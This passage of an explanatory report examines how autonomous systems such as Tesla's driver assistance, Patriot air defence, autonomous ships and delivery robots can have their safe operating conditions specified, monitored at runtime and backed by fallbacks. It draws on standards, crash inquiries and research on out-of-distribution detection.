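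Tesla's main reply is that the driver remains responsible. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the company has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and they must be ready to intervene. This accurately describes a Level 2 system, and NTSB included the driver's inattention in the probable cause of the Delray Beach crash. But a driver's duty to watch the road doesn't settle whether Tesla should let that driver turn on Autosteer where trucks cross. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. If a designer can predict that some drivers will stop watching, a warning to keep watching is a weak safeguard. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for a 2019 crash.

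Tesla stopped supplying Autopilot on new cars in the US and Canada in January 2026, after a dispute with California's Department of Motor Vehicles over the name. Buyers who want the car to steer itself must now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026). FSD is also a Level 2 system, but Tesla intends it for city streets as well as highways, so its envelope includes crossing traffic. A driver who turns it on at an intersection is therefore not making the mistake that drivers made with Autopilot.

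Conditions can still change during a journey. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation of FSD that covers 3.2 million vehicles (Associated Press, *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*, 2026). The agency was examining nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions. Tesla says newer software would have prevented three of them. In October, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in November. Redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to learn what happened in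 such cases.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots at aircraft and missiles. UNIDIR notes that it has manual, semi-automatic and fully automatic modes, and that a human operator typically decides which mode suits the situation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, another destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, damaging the radar but injuring nobody.

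According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) flying towards the battery. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado also did not respond to the battery's electronic query about whether it was friendly, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment.

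The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than the specific threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. Some of their battery's communications equipment was also still in transit, so they knew less about which aircraft were nearby.

In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about Patriot's use across the whole campaign. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, when people might not react in time. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile engaged, even a very low error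 rate per flight could kill someone, just as a good detector gives mostly false alarms when targets are rare. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

More human control would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did decide to fire. They relied on the computer's classification and had little else to check it against. In the F/A-18 case, according to Scharre's later book *Army of None*, an officer thought a ballistic missile was approaching and ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order. A different mode could have prevented that launch, while the crew that shot down the Tornado needed tighter criteria, better training or a working link to other units.

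The army had sent the Patriot batteries to Iraq to defend troops against missiles, one of the system's intended uses, so the operators were not ignoring a written limit as some Tesla drivers were. But the system's settings and the crew's training suited a different mix of threats, and adapting them to Iraq was the job of people much more senior than the crew.

### Why wide use is attractive

Designers have a commercial reason to leave a system's use unrestricted, because a product that works in more places appeals to more customers. The Associated Press reports that Tesla is trying to convince investors that its future lies in making its self-driving software ubiquitous, as its car sales fall. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also said that owners will be able to rent out their cars as driverless taxis. Restricting where or when these taxis can operate, such as in fog, would reduce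 the fares they could earn.

The way customers pay may also matter. Electrek (2026), a news site on electric vehicles, reports that Tesla replaced FSD's one-off price of $8,000 with a subscription of $99 a month. A subscriber has to stay for nearly seven years to pay $8,000, so Tesla could lose revenue if a new restriction prompted some customers to cancel. Buyers who had paid in full could not cancel. Electrek also suggests that Tesla dropped Autopilot to steer owners towards FSD, but it infers this motive from the timing, which is not proof.

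Commercial pressure is only part of the explanation, since Tesla's competitors face it too. NHTSA found that these competitors generally sold Level 2 systems under more cautious names, such as ones containing "assist", and that Tesla's combination of weak monitoring and permissive use was unusual. Recalls, lawsuits and bad publicity also make unrestricted use expensive, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

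Restrictions on autonomous weapons can prevent armed forces from carrying out some missions. UNIDIR notes that militaries want autonomy partly for places where communications are unavailable, such as underwater, or where an enemy is likely to jam them. A weapon that stopped whenever it lost contact would be useless there. Some militaries also hope that autonomous weapons will make new missions possible, or make missions affordable that were previously too expensive. States competing to be first to use AI may also accept more risk in applying it to weapons, and their rivals may then do the same.

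UNIDIR suggests that commanders may be unwilling to use a system if they would be held accountable for acts they neither intended nor foresaw. Such a commander might welcome a limit that made the weapon easier to predict, even if it ruled out some missions.

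## How can the conditions of safe use be written down?

Anyone who wants to limit a system's use needs a statement of the conditions in which it is safe. Carmakers, for example, needed to record these conditions before they could follow the NTSB's 2017 recommendation on limiting automated driving. Engineers of road vehicles write them down as an operational design domain (ODD), and ship engineers as an operational envelope. The two differ mainly in whether they cover the people in charge of the machine.

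### Road vehicles

SAE International defines the operational design domain (ODD) in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) quotes its definition of an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system or one of its features is specifically designed to work. These include limits on place, weather and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Because an ODD can belong to a single feature, a car may have one for motorway driving and another for parking.

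ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a vocabulary for writing ODDs. It sorts conditions into scenery (fixed things such as roads, junctions and signs), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The standard is mainly for Levels 3 and 4, at which the car does all the driving while its conditions hold, so a Level 2 system such as Autopilot falls outside its main scope. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

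ISO wants each boundary to be objective. If a car can cope only with light rain, its designer should specify rain of less than 2.5 millimetres an hour instead of "rain". Conditions can depend on each other. For example, a car's maximum speed might be 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Conditions can also include a time limit, such as two minutes of heavy rain.

Under ISO's rules, a less detailed entry in an operational design domain (ODD) covers more conditions. A designer who lists "rainfall" claims that the system can handle every kind of rainfall, and listing a zone covers everything inside it unless the ODD explicitly excludes something. An ODD that specifies only "the city centre" therefore includes the tram tracks, roadworks and street markets there.

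### Ships

"Operational envelope" has a more specific meaning for ships than its general one. ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary for autonomous ships, defines it as the conditions and "related operator control modes" for which the ship system is designed. It includes all "tolerable events", such as heavy weather or a failed part, for which designers have prepared a response that keeps the ship within its envelope. ISO says it drew on SAE's ODD but chose a new name because the envelope also covers operation under human control and relates differently to fallback. Lloyd's Register, which sets standards for ships and certifies them, similarly describes the envelope as an ODD extended to cover the system's configurations, changes between its states, and the division of tasks between people and automation.

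The ODD of a car's motorway feature stops applying when the driver takes over, because the feature is no longer driving. A ship, however, may still be inside its envelope after a remote operator takes over, because the envelope can include modes in which a person steers.

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) gives several reasons for treating ships differently from cars. Large ships are more expensive than cars and can do more damage, so it is worth paying people to supervise them from a control centre. They usually move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives the supervisors time to understand a situation before acting. A ship's computer also can't reliably predict what the person steering another ship will do.

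Rødseth and colleagues suggest comparing two times. The maximum response time is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe alone. The operator can safely leave the controls only if the deadline is longer than the response time. They put the response time at roughly 20 minutes for a sleeping crew and one minute for a crew that is awake but busy. If the automation can cope for five minutes, the ship is within its limits while the crew is awake and outside them when everyone is asleep, even if the sea and the weather have not changed. An ODD that covers only the ship's surroundings could not express this limit.

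The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code uses the terms "operational design domain" (ODD) and "operational envelope". Each autonomous system on board has an ODD, which is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". The operational envelope describes the whole ship's capabilities and limitations, and includes the ODDs of its systems.

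A ship does not necessarily leave its envelope when one of its systems leaves its ODD. Suppose fog makes a camera system useless, but radar and a remote operator can still keep a safe lookout. Under the code, this would be a degraded state, and the ship could continue. If the ship as a whole can't stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state planned in advance.

The envelope should specify the ship's functions, its environmental limits, the geographic area, including its traffic and radio coverage, and how people and systems divide the work. An annex suggests limits on wind speed, sea state, visibility and traffic density, such as "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", where the applicant must supply the value of X.

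The code also requires human oversight. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a commentary from the NUS Centre for International Law, suggests that this may contradict the code's definition of "autonomous". The commentary discusses a draft, but the adopted text still defines autonomous processes as ones that determine their own actions "without human intervention" under specified conditions. It also requires the people in charge to be ready to take over at all times. The definition and the requirement can be consistent if the system normally decides and a person can overrule it. However, a sleeping crew could count as ready only if the automation could cope for as long as they needed to prepare. Rødseth and colleagues propose comparing these two lengths of time.

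The code is voluntary, and the resolution adopting it "invites" governments to give effect to it on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships but not to warships. The *MASS Position paper* (2023) from IACS, an association of ship-classification societies, records an earlier plan to adopt a voluntary code in late 2024 and a mandatory one in the first half of 2026. IMO adopted the voluntary code in 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), states will first gain experience with it. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, about four years later than planned, and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

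### A delivery robot's envelope

Shakeri shows how to turn an ODD into statements that a computer can check. Each statement compares an attribute with a value and is either true or false at a given time and place. His example is a car that may operate only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. The formal version requires a speed below 60 km/h, so a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h meets the description in words but not the formal version. Few people would notice the difference when reading the description, but a program that checks the speed must be given the correct limit.

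The same approach would work for a small robot that delivers parcels on a university campus. The table gives an invented envelope for it, with readings from one November afternoon.

| Attribute | Condition | Reading | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | On one of 14 mapped paths | Path 6 | Yes |
| Time | Between 07:00 and 21:00 | 16:30 | Yes |
| Light | Above 11 lux | 40 lux | Yes |
| Rain | Five-minute average below 2.5 mm/h | 3.1 mm/h | No |
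| Wind | Gusts below 12 m/s | 6 m/s | Yes |
| Ground temperature | Above 2°C | 7°C | Yes |
| Slope | At most 8% | 3% | Yes |
| Load | At most 10 kg | 4 kg | Yes |
| Remote operator | Can take over within 30 seconds | 10 seconds | Yes |

The robot is inside its envelope only if all nine conditions hold:

inside = C₁ and C₂ and … and C₉

The rain is too heavy, so the robot is outside its envelope. Meeting the other eight conditions doesn't compensate, because a light load does not help the robot's cameras see through rain. A limit that depends on another condition can still go in the list. For example, "At most 3 km/h when the path is wet" is met if the path is dry or the robot is travelling at 3 km/h or less.

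Now suppose the designer had written "normal weather" instead of the limits on rain, wind and temperature. Someone from Bergen might consider 3.1 millimetres of rain an hour normal, while someone from Madrid might not. The check could still show that the robot was outside its envelope if it failed another condition, such as the limit on its load. But it could never show that the robot was inside, because that requires every condition to be true, and "normal weather" is neither true nor false until somebody decides what it means. A programmer who needed working software might treat the weather as normal unless there was a storm warning. The operator would probably never see this limit, because it would be in the code.

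A numerical condition can also be ambiguous. If 2 millimetres of rain falls in five minutes and then stops, the average is 24 mm/h over those five minutes but 2 mm/h over the hour. The hourly average is within the robot's limit, but the five-minute average is nearly ten times that limit. The condition therefore has to state the averaging period.

### Why completeness is hard

Suppose the designer describes the campus with 12 attributes, each with only four values. Rainfall, for example, could be dry, drizzle, rain or downpour. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations. Testing one a minute, day and night, would take about 32 years. Adding another attribute with four values would increase this to about 128 years.

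Testers can find a failure much faster if it depends on only a few attributes. If they test four values of each attribute, a failure that occurs whenever three attributes have particular values will appear in one in 64 combinations (4 × 4 × 4). A random sample of 300 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of these. Testers could still miss a failure that happens only occasionally, or only at values between the four they chose.

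Random sampling does not help with an attribute that nobody listed. Glass walls beside a path might confuse the robot's sensors, but if the designer never considered glass, all 300 tests might take place away from it. ISO accepts that, in practice, no ODD will cover every attribute or event in the place of use. Adding attributes makes the description more complete, but each one multiplies the number of combinations.

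### The York method

In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins propose a way to decide which details to include. They divide the "context of safe operation" into three parts: a model of the domain in which the system operates, the system's autonomous capabilities, and its operating scenarios. An analyst needs all three. For example, the danger from a failed front sensor on an airport shuttle depends on which people and vehicles are nearby, what the shuttle can do without the sensor, and whether it is approaching a pedestrian crossing.

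Osborne and Hawkins reject the idea of listing everything at the start. An analyst who tried this in an office might record the colour and texture of every cabinet and whether each person was wearing a hat. The engineers might then build sensors to recognise these details, even if they didn't affect safety. Osborne and Hawkins instead start with a rough description and add detail when the analysis calls for it. They illustrate this with a robot that carries small packages around an office building, using a cycle of four steps:

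1. **Design the system.** At first there is only a concept. People anywhere in the building can call the robot and send it somewhere with a package.
2. **Describe the context.** The domain model contains rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. Stairs and toilets are off limits, and the robot works during part of a normal working day. Its capabilities are simply to sense, understand, decide and act, and its scenarios come from its intended uses and possible exceptions, such as a blocked path.
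3. **Analyse safety.** The analysts look for unsafe decisions and use a HAZOP study, which examines what could happen if part of the system deviated from its intended behaviour.
4. **Set requirements and a reduced domain.** The robot must keep a minimum distance from objects, detect moving ones within a set range, and detect certain fixed objects that its sensors may find difficult. The analysts also identify changes that would take it outside its normal domain.

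Each new design decision starts another round. After choosing the robot's sensors, the team added the brightness, angle and temperature of the light to the domain model, along with three awkward objects: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three objects in every lighting condition. The team then specified the minimum equipment the robot needed to detect fixed objects in the dark.

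The method also helps analysts choose the right variable to limit. For the campus robot, rain might matter because it makes the path slippery or because it covers the camera lens. A wet path can stay slippery after the rain stops, and a splash from a puddle can cover the lens on a dry day. A limit on rainfall would miss both cases. If the analysis shows these are the real dangers, the designer can replace the rainfall limit with limits on grip and lens visibility. Osborne and Hawkins note that engineers can already measure both reliably, but can't yet forecast rain for an exact location.

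Some conditions require the robot to be more cautious but not to stop. Osborne and Hawkins describe these in a "reduced operational domain model". At 11 lux or less, for example, the office robot may have to slow down. If the room lights and the infrared camera both fail in the dark, the robot is effectively blind, and continuing may be unsafe. An earlier proposal by Colwell and colleagues covered only changes in the vehicle, such as a failed sensor. Osborne and Hawkins also include changes in the surroundings and combinations of the two. The blindness example involves three conditions, so even a test plan that covered every pair of conditions could miss it.

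The York method shortens the list but can't guarantee that it is complete, because analysts can only investigate dangers that occur to them. Osborne and Hawkins had tried it on one application and had not yet integrated it with ordinary safety engineering. They acknowledged that its effectiveness needed further testing.

### What should an ODD contain?

Osborne and Hawkins list six published definitions of an operational design domain (ODD), some of which conflict. One includes everything a vehicle's system can encounter on the road, so it sets no limit, while another includes only some of the situations a human driver could handle. Shakeri blames part of the confusion on SAE, which doesn't define "operating condition" or "restriction". He also objects to the term "ODD taxonomy" for ISO's list of roads, weather and traffic. The list describes the world in which vehicles operate, whereas an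 ODD is the part of that world a particular vehicle is designed for.

People disagree about whether an ODD describes where designers intend a vehicle to work or where it works safely. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, consider this a failure within the taxis' ODD. If the ODD included only conditions in which the taxis worked safely, any conditions that caused an unsafe failure would be outside it by definition, and nobody could be sure of the boundary in advance. The intended conditions are more useful as a specification because a designer can write them down before the vehicle is used. But a vehicle could then be unsafe inside its ODD, so the designer still needs evidence that it is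 safe there.

Engineers also disagree about whether an ODD should include limits on the vehicle's behaviour. In September 2022, another robotaxi stopped on San Francisco's streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Thieme and colleagues conclude that an envelope needs a statement of the behaviour expected inside it. Czarnecki, whom Osborne and Hawkins cite, would allow an ODD to limit a vehicle's behaviour and physical state as well as its environment. Osborne and Hawkins would put these limits in separate safety requirements. Either arrangement can work if people read the conditions and the expected behaviour together, as they would the assumptions and guarantees in a software specification.

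IMO and ISO also treat a vehicle's internal condition differently. IMO includes component failures in the ODD of a ship's system, while ISO discusses the internal condition of road vehicles in an annex, under the separate name "operational design conditions". ISO also leaves the driver's role out of the ODD. A buyer comparing two ODDs therefore needs to know which definition each designer used. If neither ODD mentions a broken camera, one designer may have forgotten about it and the other may have covered it in a different document.

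The definition can also affect which dangers analysts investigate. Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue that an ODD's primary purpose is to confine safety analysis to what is necessary, provided the models behind it are complete and correct. Osborne and Hawkins think this reverses the proper order, because the analysis should determine how much detail the model needs. Their approach seems safer, since analysts who look only inside the ODD may never discover a danger it omits.

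### General or local descriptions?

A general description of where a robot may operate, such as "any paved path at least 1.5 metres wide", is easier to reuse than a list such as "these 14 mapped paths", because it could apply to many campuses instead of one. But the designer who maps the 14 paths may notice a glass wall beside one of them. On a second campus, a robot limited only by the general description could meet every written condition and still drive towards a glass wall that its sensors miss.

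Rødseth and colleagues argue for general descriptions of ships. They reviewed guidelines from Norway's maritime authority and five classification societies, and found that all but one required information about the specific area of operation. This ties a ship's approval to that area, so an owner who moves the ship may need a costly new approval. They propose an envelope that would cover any area with suitable conditions.

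IMO's code did not adopt this proposal, since the code's envelope includes the geographic area. But if a change affects the ship's planned operations, the code calls for repeating only the affected part of the risk assessment. This should take less work than starting again, though the national authority can decide how much is necessary.

Engineers have more reason to include local detail when they don't yet know which differences between places matter. For the septic shock models, "intensive-care patients" would have described the patients in both Boston and Amsterdam, but not how the hospitals differed in recording their data.

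ISO offers a partial solution by describing the vehicle and the place separately. The ODD describes the conditions the vehicle is designed for, while the "target operational domain" describes the conditions where people plan to use it. ISO says that the target domain will often include conditions outside the ODD, but also that one can generally expect the ODD to cover the whole target domain. The second statement makes more sense as a requirement for buyers to set than as a description of what usually happens. Where the target domain goes beyond the ODD, the vehicle needs further safety measures.

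For the delivery robot, the designer could write one general ODD and the operator could survey each new campus. The survey would have to cover more than the attributes in the ODD, or it would miss the glass wall too. The surveyor also could not treat glass as safe just because the ODD does not exclude it, since a broad entry such as "paved paths" may include paths with glass walls that the designer never considered. If the surveyor finds something the designer has not tested, the operator should keep the robot away from it until someone has tested it.

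## Can a system notice that it has left those conditions, and what should it do then?

Suppose the campus delivery robot sets off on a dry afternoon and heavy rain starts when it is halfway along path 6. The trip is now outside the written envelope, but that makes no difference unless the robot has a runtime monitor, a component that compares the weather with the envelope during operation. The robot's fallback is what it does after the monitor raises an alarm, such as slowing down, calling a remote operator or parking.

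A monitor can measure the conditions that the designer wrote down, such as position, light and rain. Out-of-distribution detection checks for inputs unlike the training data. The robot may need both, since its envelope covers heavy rain but not a path full of foam from a student party.

### Checking the written conditions

Each condition in the envelope needs a measurement. Position can come from a satellite receiver, time from a clock, and rainfall from a gauge or a weather service. The monitor compares each reading with its limit, and engineers can test the monitor with values just above and just below that limit.

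Missing readings are more awkward. The designer has to decide in advance whether the monitor will assume dry weather or treat the condition as unmet if the rain gauge breaks. Assuming dry weather would keep the robot going after it had lost a safeguard. Readings can also hover around a limit. If the average rainfall swings between 2.4 and 2.6 mm an hour, a robot with a single limit of 2.5 would keep stopping and starting. A lower limit for restarting, such as 2.0, prevents this.

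Some conditions have no sensor of their own, so the monitor has to infer them. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis, compares the lane markings and landmarks that a vehicle's sensors find with those on a detailed map. A mismatch may mean that the vehicle has left its ODD, but it may also be a passing error. Sun therefore uses a Bayesian network, which combines the evidence with failure rates from earlier tests to give a probability. For example, suppose a vehicle is outside its ODD 5% of the time, and that mismatches occur in 60% of readings outside the ODD and 2% of readings inside it. After one mismatch, the probability that the vehicle is outside is

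0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 61%.

A monitor can check the system's own health and behaviour as well as its surroundings. In a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a safety monitor with an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. On the delivery robot, these might respond to rain, a failing camera and a sudden swerve. They also ask designers to justify how they combine the guards. For instance, a blocked rain gauge could give the environmental guard a dry reading while passing every electrical test in the health guard.

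These checks cover only the conditions on the list, and the limits may be out of date. If the university repaves a path with smoother stone, the robot may slip at 4°C, even though its minimum is 2°C, because the designer tested it on the old surface. Leahy and colleagues point out that neither runtime monitors nor out-of-distribution detectors are designed to reveal this kind of error. The researchers call for methods that can distinguish a system outside its envelope from one whose model of the envelope is wrong.

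### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A neural network that sorts images into classes first gives each class a raw number, and then converts these numbers into probabilities. If the raw numbers for "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "wall" are 8, 2 and 1, the probability of a pedestrian is

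e⁸ / (e⁸ + e² + e¹) = 99.7%.

The detector flags an image if its highest probability is low. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the network's raw numbers, so an image with raw numbers of 3, −3 and −4 gets 99.7%, the same as an image whose numbers are all higher by the same amount. The lower numbers may mean that the network found little evidence for any class, and the conversion into probabilities discards that information.

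An energy score preserves information about the overall size of the raw numbers. The score is the negative logarithm of the fraction's denominator, and it equals −8.0 for the first image and −3.0 for the second. A higher score suggests a less familiar image. This helps only if unfamiliar images tend to produce small raw numbers, but some produce large ones.

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. They usually compare features, the numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features, x, are from their average in training, μ:

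d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose the features are the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the path, which normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. If the sky is two standard deviations above average and the path is two below, the distance is 8.9, because a bright sky over a dark path is much rarer. A monitor that checked each brightness separately would treat the two images alike.

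A detector that compares inputs with the average of the training data can miss unfamiliar ones when that data falls into separate groups. A robot trained at noon and under street lamps at night might have no examples from dusk, yet the light at dusk may be close to the average of the two. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest training examples, so it can flag an input that falls between the groups.

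Designers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. They need no unfamiliar examples to do this, but they can't infer from that figure what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. To find out, testers commonly train a model on one collection of images and see whether the detector can pick out images from another. The result depends on the second collection, so a detector that recognises cartoons as unfamiliar may still accept foggy scenes.

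Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may look very unfamiliar without making the path unsuitable. But if a suitable and an unsuitable setting produce identical inputs, as in the example of the soldier and the farmer, both will look familiar.

### What the theory rules out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) ask whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably from familiar ones alone. They use the "probably approximately correct" standard, under which a problem is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the lowest error that any permitted model could achieve. They find a condition that every learnable case must meet, and prove that detection is not learnable by this standard in several scenarios.

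An invented example shows how such a result can arise. Suppose a robot's camera produces dim images that all look the same. On campus A, 10% of them come from unfamiliar situations, while on campus B 90% do. The detector is trained only on images from familiar situations, which look the same on both campuses, so the trained detector will also be the same. If it accepts an image with probability q, its error rate is 0.9 − 0.8q on campus A and 0.1 + 0.8q on campus B. The two rates add up to 1, so the detector is wrong at least half the time on at least one campus. A detector designed for a known campus would be wrong only 10% of the time, by accepting every image on A or rejecting every image on B. More familiar images would not help, because they contain no information about how common the unfamiliar ones are.

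The example depends on an overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two never looked alike, this obstacle would disappear. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one number of examples to be enough for all cases, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the number vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, and the paper gives learning algorithms for the learnable cases. However, a designer who doesn't know which case applies may not know how many examples to collect. The theory therefore allows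 for useful detectors, but not for one that works whatever the unfamiliar inputs look like.

### Can a machine judge its own competence?

A robot may recognise everything around it and still be unable to do its task, perhaps because the route is too long for its battery. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore propose in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that a machine should estimate its competence at a particular task. They focus on systems that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability and reward of each outcome. Their running example is a delivery robot in an environment with an adversary.

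The framework has five indicators:

- **Outcome assessment:** how likely the plan is to produce acceptable results.
- **Solver quality:** how good the robot's planning method is for this problem.
- **Model quality:** how well the robot's model and data match the world.
- **Alignment:** how well the robot's objective matches what its user wants.
- **Past experience:** how the robot has performed before.

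In a simplified version of outcome assessment, a robot could simulate its plan 1,000 times before setting off. Suppose it arrives within 20 minutes in 940 of the simulations. It can accept the job if the operator requires a 90% chance of arriving on time, but should refuse if the operator requires 99%. Israelsen and colleagues let a human evaluator set this standard, so the same robot with the same plan could be competent for one customer and not for another.

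The simulations use the robot's own model of the world. If that model shows a path as open when a crane is blocking it, all 1,000 simulations contain the same error. The model-quality indicator is meant to catch such errors, but Israelsen and colleagues work out detailed calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. They say the other three indicators, including model quality, raise difficult fundamental problems. This gap matters for context-agnostic systems because an unsuitable setting is often one that the model misrepresents.

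Self-assessment is still useful when a task is too hard for reasons the model represents, such as a long route with a weak battery. Israelsen and colleagues also distinguish assessments made before, during and after a task. Comparing forecasts with results would show the delivery robot's operator whether deliveries given a 94% chance of success succeed about 94% of the time.

### How sure should the monitor be?

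Whether it comes from a Bayesian network, a detector or a simulation, the monitor's result is usually uncertain. Let p be the probability that the setting is unsuitable. Suppose a needless stop costs S and continuing in an unsuitable setting costs H. Continuing has an expected cost of pH. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)S, because the stop is needless only if the setting is suitable. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

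p > S / (S + H).

With S = 1 and H = 99, the robot should stop whenever the probability that its setting is unsuitable exceeds 1%. This seems very cautious, and it causes many false alarms. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 trips, and the probability is 0.1% on 8,000 of them, 2% on 1,500, 15% on 400 and 60% on the last 100. On average, 158 trips will involve an unsuitable setting.

| The robot stops if p is | Stops | Needless stops | Unsuitable trips it continues | Total cost if H = 99 | Total cost if H = 9 |
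|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (it never stops) | 0 | 0 | 158 | 15,642 | 1,422 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 98 | 9,742 | 922 |
| 15% or more | 500 | 380 | 38 | 4,142 | 722 |
| 2% or more | 2,000 | 1,850 | 8 | 2,642 | 1,922 |
| (it always stops) | 10,000 | 9,842 | 0 | 9,842 | 9,842 |

If H is 99, the best policy is to stop on 2,000 trips, even though 92.5% of those stops are needless. An operator who judged the monitor by its share of correct alarms would want to raise the threshold, which would increase the total loss. If H is 9, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, and the robot should stop on only 500 trips.

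The monitor's readings are the same in both of the last columns, so they don't show which threshold is right. Somebody has to decide how many late parcels are as bad as one collision. The shop that sends the parcels pays for the delays, while pedestrians suffer most of the injuries. The shop and pedestrians may therefore give very different answers. UNIDIR's point that humans choose how much uncertainty to accept applies here as much as to weapons.

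The formula also needs an accurate value of p. Converting a detector's score into a probability requires an estimate of how common unsuitable settings are, for the same reason that an alarm is more likely to be false when targets are rare.

A monitor that checks more often raises more false alarms. If a robot's monitor checks ten times a second and 0.01% of the checks give a false alarm, it will raise 3.6 false alarms an hour on average. The designer can make the robot wait for five alarms in a row before responding, which removes most isolated errors. But the fifth alarm comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.8 m in that time.

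### Choosing a fallback

Engineers have to choose and verify the system's fallback, because an alarm alone does not determine which response is best. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as required. The vehicle could brake earlier from then on, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop.

Handing control to a person can work if there is enough time. Thieme and colleagues describe the first recorded pedestrian death involving an automated driving system, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly predict her path or slow down. Its designers were relying on the driver to take over, but the driver was looking at a phone. A remote operator may have even less information, because someone in a control centre can miss sounds and movements that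 would be obvious on board. For ships, Rødseth and colleagues propose comparing the time a person needs to take over with the time the automation can cope alone. The same comparison applies to any handover.

Reduced operation means continuing with tighter limits, such as a lower speed. It is useful when those limits address the danger. Driving at half speed in fog gives a car more time to react to what its cameras detect, but it may not stop the car from driving off a broken bridge.

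A safe stop doesn't need a person or a suitable route ahead, but the main software may be too faulty to carry it out. Engineers developed the Simplex design in the 1990s partly to handle this problem. A Simplex system has two controllers. The main controller does the task and may be too complex to verify, perhaps because it includes a learned model. The backup controller only has to keep the machine safe and is simple enough to verify. A switching component gives control to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

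For a robot approaching the edge of its permitted area, "in time" means before the stopping distance runs out. If the robot is moving at speed v, the switch takes effect after a delay t, and the brakes slow the robot at a rate a, the distance it needs is

vt + v²/(2a).

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 1 m/s², the robot travels 1 m before it starts braking and 2 m while braking, so the switch must come at least 3 m before the boundary. If a wet path halves the braking, the distance increases to 5 m. If the robot slows to 1 m/s on a dry path, it falls to 1 m. The designer should add a margin for errors in the measured position. With a margin of 1 m, a robot that is 2 m closer to the boundary than its receiver indicates would stop 1 m past it.

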